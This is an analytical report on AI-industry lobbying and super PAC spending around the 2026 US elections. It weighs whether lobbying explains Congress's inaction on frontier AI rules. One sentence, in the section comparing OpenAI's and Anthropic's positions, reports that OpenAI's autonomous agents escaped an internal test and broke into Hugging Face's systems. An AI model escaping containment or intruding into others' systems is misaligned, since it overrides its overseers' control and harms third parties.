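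Both networks have made their money harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs by spring 2026. Yet the group lists transparency among its main policy aims. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

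### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The company says it barred the group from using either gift to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026). Many news outlets had assumed that the first gift would pay for campaign advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

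Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can give to election campaigns himself. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that he gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC.

Anthropic's gifts can still help Public First in elections. A 501(c)(4) may not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must stay below half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections and stay under half. Without Anthropic's money, it would have to spend some of those donors' money on education.

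Public education can also resemble campaigning. In an election year, Public First Action told viewers in an advertisement that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. Because the group didn't tell viewers how to vote, the advertisement could count as issue advertising, which a 501(c)(4) can run without treating it as election work.

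A lobbying report would rarely show the full cost of such a campaign.

Advertisements that openly support a candidate often don't mention AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big promoted Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, as having "fought back against MAGA", while another AI-funded advertisement praised the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement gave voters a reason to connect the candidate with AI policy.

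Some of Public First's messages were more closely related to its cause. Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that the group's early advertising for Senator Pete Ricketts would promote his support for keeping AI chips from China.

### Chris Stewart, lobbyist and election organiser

Chris Stewart, the former Republican congressman who lobbies for the AI Policy Network through Skyline Capitol, is also a founder of Public First. According to Libnanews, the group's launch statement presents him and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, as the effort's leaders. This fits a Reuters report, republished by NDTV as *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*, that two former members of Congress started Public First Action in late 2025.

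Stewart did both jobs at the same time. The AI Policy Network still listed him as a lobbyist in July 2026, when Public First was spending heavily on congressional races. His pay from Public First, if any, and his role in choosing which candidates to support are unconfirmed.

One of those candidates was Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who had been Stewart's legal counsel and succeeded him in Congress. She has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, so Public First had a reason to back her whether or not Stewart was involved. Even so, a lobbyist may get a warmer reception from a member's office if his other organisation has just helped re-elect her.

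None of this appears in Skyline's quarterly reports. The half-yearly contribution report may disclose some of it, because a lobbyist must use it to name any political committee he established or controls. It is unconfirmed whether Stewart has named a Public First committee there.

Carson has similarly been president of ARI, the nonprofit with the largest lobbying budget. Public First therefore connects the two biggest lobbying operations among the AI policy nonprofits. This is better evidence of a network than a shared donor would be, because the same people make decisions in more than one organisation.

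### What the money achieved in 2026

The figures below for primary and general election spending run to 20 October and come from CNBC's count of FEC records, which UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* summarised. The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First and its allies |
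|---|---|---|
| Congressional primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| Congressional general elections | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Total for the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (Public First alone, by its own count) |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 (Public First alone) |

The totals are much higher than the amounts for congressional races. They probably include other costs and spending on state races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida.

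*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks put $21.3 million of their $50.7 million in primary spending into one congressional race in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the June primary, 39 percent to 35.

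Leading the Future kept out one supporter of AI regulation, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. The defeat also mobilised donors on the other side and angered OpenAI's employees. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman then dropped plans to give a second $25 million and told staff that the subject had become "so much of a distraction". Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, also stopped giving.

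Both networks mostly stayed out of competitive races in the autumn. According to Sledge, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The largest exception was South Carolina, where American Mission and a new super PAC called Building the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

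Building the Future also shows how the sources of late spending can stay hidden. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $2.51 million in spending by the group for Graham, but no money raised up to 30 September, the end of the latest period the tracker covers, so the group's donors don't appear there.

Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First won 59 percent, but these rates are weak evidence of which network chose better, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won without help. Democrats also did very well everywhere that night, which affected both networks' Republicans.

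Who the winners are matters more. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws and are likely to work on AI policy in Congress. Leading the Future can be less sure of its own winners. Donalds publicly backed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose, and McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

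Leading the Future may not need reliable allies, though. A bill must pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and survive a possible veto, so its opponents need to win at only one of these stages.

### Election money and lobbying money

AI donors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't disclose their donors ahead of the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Lobbying firms reported almost $130 million in 2025 income on filings that mentioned AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $180 million counts gifts over an election cycle, some of them unspent, while the $130 million covers a single year and includes payment for a great deal of work on other subjects.

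OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $15.5 million on lobbying from January 2025 to September 2026. The Brockmans' donation to Leading the Future and Anthropic's two gifts total $65 million, more than four times as much, although the Brockmans gave their own money and Anthropic's gifts can't be spent on elections.

The difference between political money and lobbying budgets is greatest for the groups that want stricter rules. Public First's $63 million is 25 to 35 times the nonprofits' estimated lobbying budget for 2025. Its spending on Bores alone would have covered Skyline Capitol's $15,000 monthly retainer for 83 years.

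Election money is also less steady than lobbying fees. Brockman and Conway withdrew within months of one unpopular campaign, while Skyline's fee seems to have stayed the same from one quarter to the next. Leading the Future still finished the 2026 campaign with just over $20 million left and plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

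## Does the growth of lobbying explain federal policy on frontier AI?

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, and many critics blame lobbyists. In their report for Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in AI lobbyists, most of them corporate, "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". They document the surge in detail but don't test whether it had that effect.

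The argument has four premises:

1. AI lobbying has grown greatly.
2. Most of it serves companies.
3. Those companies oppose binding rules on frontier AI.
4. Lobbying on this scale changes what Congress does.

The conclusion is that lobbying is why Congress has passed no such rules. Even if all four premises are true, this follows only if Congress would have passed the rules without the lobbying.

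### Old lobbyists, new subject

The number of AI lobbyists has nearly tripled since 2022, so the first premise is true. But Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress thinks that many technology lobbyists have simply "rebranded" themselves, and Public Citizen's own figures support him. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238, while the number of all federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036. Even if every additional lobbyist worked on AI, about 1,200 more must have come from other subjects or started to mention AI in reports on work they already did. (This is approximate, because people also leave the profession.)

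Only the lobbyists who switched to AI from other subjects put new pressure on Congress, and the filings rarely show who they are. Lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic clearly grew, since both companies started with almost none.

The timing also weakens the argument. AI lobbying was flat from 2020 through 2022 and then surged, but Congress passed no rules on frontier AI in either period, so the surge can't explain a change in the outcome. Public Citizen could plausibly reply that Congress had no reason to act before ChatGPT and would have acted afterwards if lobbyists hadn't stopped it, but counting lobbyists can't show that.

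Most bills fail even without unusual opposition. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. In recent Congresses roughly 2 percent of bills have become law, and at that rate about two of the 99 would pass. In 2025, during the lobbying boom, Congress did enact a narrow AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

### Most corporate clients have other business

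Companies and their trade groups account for 82 percent of the lobbyist-client pairs in Public Citizen's data for 2025, but few of these pairs involve companies that build frontier models. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google had 211 between them, or 3.5 percent of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic fell below the cut-off for Public Citizen's ranking, so they had at most 28 each. Including both companies would raise the share to at most 4.4 percent.

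This understates the developers' influence, because trade associations also lobby for them. Including the Chamber of Commerce, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Roundtable would raise the share to about 7 percent, although these groups also represent many other companies.

Much of the rest comes from companies that use AI or sell it for a particular purpose. The medical device maker Medtronic and the drug industry's trade group each had 30 AI lobbyists, and the American Hospital Association had 28. Joel Richard, a lobbyist at Invariant, told Bloomberg Government that every sector was trying "either to secure advantages in the marketplace or to secure government contracts". An arms maker wants the Pentagon to buy its drones, and a bank may want to know how lending rules apply to automated decisions. Neither needs a view on whether OpenAI should submit to audits,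 and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't regulate either one.

Some corporate lobbying works against AI developers. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants Congress and the White House to protect copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Its chairman, Mitch Glazier, described "a grand evolution within the administration" on the industry's issues between May and December of that year.

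The second premise is therefore true but gives the conclusion little support. What matters is what frontier developers and their allies want.

### Anthropic and OpenAI on binding rules

The two developers have often disagreed, and OpenAI has changed its position more than once.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that the government should license the most powerful models. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, and argued that such rules should be federal. By March 2025 it was asking the White House to override state AI laws. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes a memo of OpenAI's priorities that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, discussed at the White House that month. The priorities included overriding state AI laws and getting permission to train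 AI on copyrighted material. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

Anthropic has been more consistent. It asked for changes to SB 1047 and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as too blunt, but wrote that a federal transparency standard could later replace state laws. Anthropic objected only to preemption without a federal standard.

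| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Opposed it | Sought changes, then cautiously favoured it |
| SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, 2025 | Did not endorse it before it passed | Endorsed it |
| Preemption, 2025 | Asked the White House for it | Opposed the moratorium, but would accept preemption by a federal transparency standard |
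| Federal rules | Called for mandatory rules in September 2026 | Called for mandatory transparency rules in 2025 |

OpenAI's latest change came after its autonomous agents escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infobae, OpenAI's lobbying report for that quarter lists frameworks for safety oversight and cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models. The company also lobbied for antitrust protection so that competitors could share information. These topics fit its public call for rules, although the report doesn't show how strict OpenAI wanted the rules to be.

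Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes corporate influence in government, accuses OpenAI of praising regulation in general while trying to weaken each state bill. The group says that OpenAI helped weaken bills in New York and California, then in May 2026 endorsed an Illinois bill modelled on them. Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism", in which large states pass similar laws that together work like a national standard. The accusation may be right, but OpenAI could also sincerely prefer modest, uniform rules to many conflicting ones. In either case, it has supported some binding rules.

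Anthropic's position serves its interests too. It already publishes safety policies, so a law requiring its competitors to do the same would burden it relatively little. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. If he was right, its lobbying should produce more regulation, which is the opposite of what Public Citizen's argument implies.

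The two companies disagree about safety law but share other interests. Both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House in 2025, so a count of AI lobbyists can include people who represent both companies on electricity.

The third premise is false for Anthropic and too simple for OpenAI. It fits Andreessen Horowitz better, because the firm's founders helped fund Leading the Future. It would be more accurate to say that most large AI companies oppose strict rules, especially state rules, but disagree about which federal rules they would accept.

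### Does more lobbying change what Congress does?

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, tested whether the side with more resources usually wins. They chose 98 federal issues at random from those that lobbyists had worked on, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, while the side with more high-ranking allies in government did much better. On about six in ten issues, policy had not changed after four years.

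Money and success are weakly linked partly because rich and poor groups often work on the same side. Existing policy also already reflects past lobbying, so wealthy groups may be defending earlier victories. The study therefore shows that comparing the two sides' budgets is a poor way to predict the next change in policy, but not that money has no influence on politics.

The study's finding about the status quo helps Public Citizen's case. Opponents of frontier AI rules are defending the status quo, so they could succeed with much less influence than supporters would need.

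Hall and Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) explains how lobbying might matter even if it changes nobody's mind. Members of Congress have little time and few staff for most subjects. Lobbyists give research, political intelligence and draft text to members who already agree with them, so those members can do more for their shared goals. A member who has always distrusted AI regulation may then write an amendment against it instead of just voting no. The same theory applies to nonprofits, which can help a sympathetic member write a bill on AI testing. On this view, lobbying mainly affects how hard members work on an issue, which doesn't show up in a vote count.

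Other researchers have found large financial returns to lobbying. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, studied a temporary tax cut that Congress gave multinational companies in 2004. They estimated that companies that lobbied for it saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent. But companies with the most money abroad had the most reason to lobby and would have saved the most anyway. A tax break also gives each company a benefit it can easily measure, which makes it harder to compare with general AI safety rules.

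*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2016) estimates that lobbying spending had a very small effect on whether an energy proposal became law, but that companies still earned an average return of more than 130 percent because so much money was at stake.

Suppose a strict AI law would cost a developer $1 billion. If lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing from 20 percent to 19 percent, the lobbying would be worth $10 million to the developer. That is more than three times what either OpenAI or Anthropic spent on lobbying in 2025. A company can therefore sensibly spend millions opposing a bill even when its lobbying will almost certainly not change whether the bill passes.

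There is less research on AI policy itself. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends policy towards its own interests and away from the public's. Fifteen described agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take seriously, and 13 described direct advocacy. Some also mentioned companies' influence over academic research and the media. These expert opinions about how capture might work can't show how often it happens, but they suggest that a company could influence policy long before Congress has a bill to vote on.

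Lobbying may have influenced Representative Jay Obernolte's position on licensing frontier AI. In 2024, after months of talks with IBM and its allies, he told Politico that licensing was "the wrong path" and that more of his colleagues had begun to share his doubts. But he has a master's degree in AI and may have reached that view himself. Two years later he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports, so even if industry lobbyists persuaded him to oppose licensing, he still supported other binding rules.

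### The preemption fight

Preemption is a good test because large technology companies wanted Congress to act. In spring 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill, which could pass the Senate with a simple majority and therefore without Democratic votes. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to keep the moratorium. Its opponents included Anthropic, many state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors.

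The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The four companies together spent about $66.6 million on lobbying in 2025, roughly thirty times the estimate for the AI policy nonprofits. Most of that money went on other subjects, but the companies had far more to spend than the nonprofits.

The vote made the opposition look larger than it was. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed to a shorter moratorium but withdrew her support, partly out of concern for child safety and her state's musicians. Senator Ted Cruz's compromise collapsed without her, and even he voted to remove the moratorium. The outcome depended on a few Republicans, and Bloomberg Government also attributes the removal to objections from Republican senators.

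A comparison of lobbying budgets leaves out some of the moratorium's most effective opponents. Governors and attorneys general don't have to register as lobbyists when they contact Congress in their official roles, so their appeals don't count toward lobbying totals. The record industry, which shared Blackburn's concern for musicians, does appear in the filings, but it is listed as a corporate client.

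In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were promoting new language to block the enforcement of state AI laws. House leaders considered putting it in the annual defence bill, but the final bill didn't include it.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing his executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. AI companies could fairly claim some influence over the order, since OpenAI had asked the White House for preemption nine months earlier. But an order can't do everything a statute can. National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) argued that a footnote in OpenAI's submission to the White House could weaken the legal case for the order.

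The filings add little to this account. OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025, in the U.S. Senate database, shows $890,000 in expenses and contacts with both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Labor departments. It lists broad topics such as AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. It names no bill and doesn't mention preemption or the executive order. The report shows that OpenAI lobbied the White House in the quarter when Trump signed the order, but not whether they discussed it.

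In 2026 the campaign against state laws had mixed results outside Congress. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broad AI law. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in March and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it.

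Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws became narrower during 2026. The White House's four-page plan of March 2026 was a starting point, and Axios reported that Republicans would struggle to fit all its aims into a bill that Democrats would also support. The House draft that followed in June proposed only three years of preemption. It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The FRONTIER Act then did not preempt state rules for businesses that only use AI, and by November Lori Trahan wanted only floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA wasn't among the nine organisations her office quoted in praise of the bill.

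Moore connects the growth of AI lobbying with this push for preemption. If growth on that scale reliably changed what Congress does, the companies should have got more than they did. Public Citizen's strongest reply would be that it is easier to block a law than to pass one. But blocking federal action gave these companies only part of what they wanted. They avoided federal rules but were still subject to the state laws they were trying to remove.

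### The chip export fight

Nvidia had the simpler aim of stopping Congress from passing the GAIN AI Act. It argued that American buyers didn't need first claim on its chips because it wouldn't leave them short. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) describes supporters pressing Senate leaders that September to keep the measure in the defence bill.

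Lawmakers left the bill out in December. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* calls this a major win for Nvidia. It was also a loss for Microsoft and Amazon, which had supported the bill and whose access to chips it would have protected. Together they spent more than five times as much on lobbying in 2025 as Nvidia did, though they may not have worked very hard on this bill. Nvidia had a more valuable ally in the White House, which also lobbied against the bill. This matches what Baumgartner and colleagues found about high-ranking allies.

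Senator Jim Banks put Nvidia's spending on lobbying against his bill at $5 million. That seems too high, because NOTUS reports that the company spent slightly less than that on all its lobbying in 2025. Nvidia's report for the last quarter, reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, shows $1.46 million in expenses and lists the defence bill and the Chip Security Act, but also energy, quantum computing, competition policy and workforce development. The cost of opposing Banks's bill was therefore probably well below $5 million, unless lobbying by other groups is included.

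Those other groups may have spent a lot. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes a nearly $10.5 million campaign to preserve chip sales to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a board member. Adding the campaign's cost to Nvidia's own expenses could count the company's association dues twice.

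The filings also leave out the people who may have mattered most. Nvidia (2026) listed five lobbyists in its report for the first quarter of that year, but not Teter or the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. CBS's sources said Teter spoke with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Those conversations may have taken place in another quarter, or Teter may have been below the 20 percent threshold. The report lists contacts with Commerce, the Treasury and the National Security Council. It names the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act but does not give Nvidia's position on either.

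Huang's access to the president seems to have helped Nvidia after the defence bill was settled. Lau and colleagues write that the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. This is the best evidence in either case that lobbying changed policy, although officials such as Sacks already believed that selling American chips abroad would help the United States lead in AI.

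Nvidia was in a much weaker position a year later, despite spending more.

| | Late 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's quarterly lobbying expenses | $1.46 million, fourth quarter | $2.15 million, third quarter |
| President's position | The White House lobbied against the GAIN AI Act | Trump backed keeping the more advanced Blackwell chips from China |
| Republican leaders in Congress | Mostly quiet | The House speaker and Senate majority leader expected new limits |
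| Defence bill | Negotiators left out the GAIN AI Act | Committee leaders cleared three chip bills for inclusion |

Congress was interested in tighter controls on AI chip exports to China. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. Despite that support, the bill waited most of the year.

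Companies spend more on lobbying when they feel threatened, so rising spending does not show that lobbying fails. Brendan Steinhauser, whose nonprofit wants stricter rules, told POGO that AI companies are spending so much because the public is demanding regulation. Public Citizen's argument has the same problem, because the threat of new rules could have caused much of the growth in lobbying.

Lobbying may still have affected the details. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have stopped companies such as ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, from servicing certain equipment in China. Eastland reports that the newer version would let them do so with American permission. The bill would also have American officials negotiate with allies before imposing the controls on foreign companies. The final text wasn't yet public in early December, and the White House could still ask for changes.

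### Other reasons for inaction

Party division explains much of the deadlock over preemption. The White House wants light federal rules that override state laws, while many Democrats want strong federal rules that leave stricter state laws in force. Neither side could get 60 votes in the Senate for its version. Division among Republicans mattered even more in 2025, when the moratorium needed only Republican votes and couldn't get enough. Party division explains little about chip export policy, since Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren both wanted tighter controls.

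The election will not remove this obstacle, because Democrats will have only 56 senators in January.

AI falls under the jurisdiction of many committees, which slows Congress. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wants a joint panel of both chambers. Some Democrats who are about to lead committees oppose such panels, partly to protect their own authority. A single chairman can also have great power over legislation, as Tim Scott of the Senate Banking Committee did when he was the last person who had to approve the chip bills. But party leaders can bypass slow committees by attaching a measure to a must-pass bill. They tried this twice with preemption and failed both times, so jurisdiction can't have been the main obstacle to preemption.

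Competition with China has pushed Congress both toward and away from regulation. Opponents of frontier rules argue that regulation would slow American developers and let China catch up. Supporters of chip controls also want to stay ahead of China, but they want Congress to do so by restricting an American company. Fear of China helps explain which arguments persuade members, but it can't explain why Congress would generally avoid binding rules.

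*The president's position* fits the chip case best. Nvidia won in 2025 with White House support, and the chip bills advanced in 2026 after Trump backed at least part of their aim. His support was much less useful on preemption, because a president can often stop a bill by opposing it but can't guarantee the votes to pass one. He wanted Congress to override state laws and couldn't get it to do so, even with Republicans in control.

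Presidential opposition and division within Congress together therefore seem to explain federal policy in these cases better than the amount of lobbying does. Even if no company lobbied against them, supporters of frontier rules would still have the difficult task of assembling a majority that agrees on preemption, getting a bill through several committees, and then winning over a president who prefers light regulation.

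Lobbying may still have helped form the president's position. Huang pressed Trump personally on chips, and Marc Andreessen, whose firm lobbies on AI, advises the president. Public Citizen's argument would be stronger if it focused on access to the White House rather than the number of lobbyists in Congress. It would also be harder to test, because nobody can observe what the president would have decided without that access.
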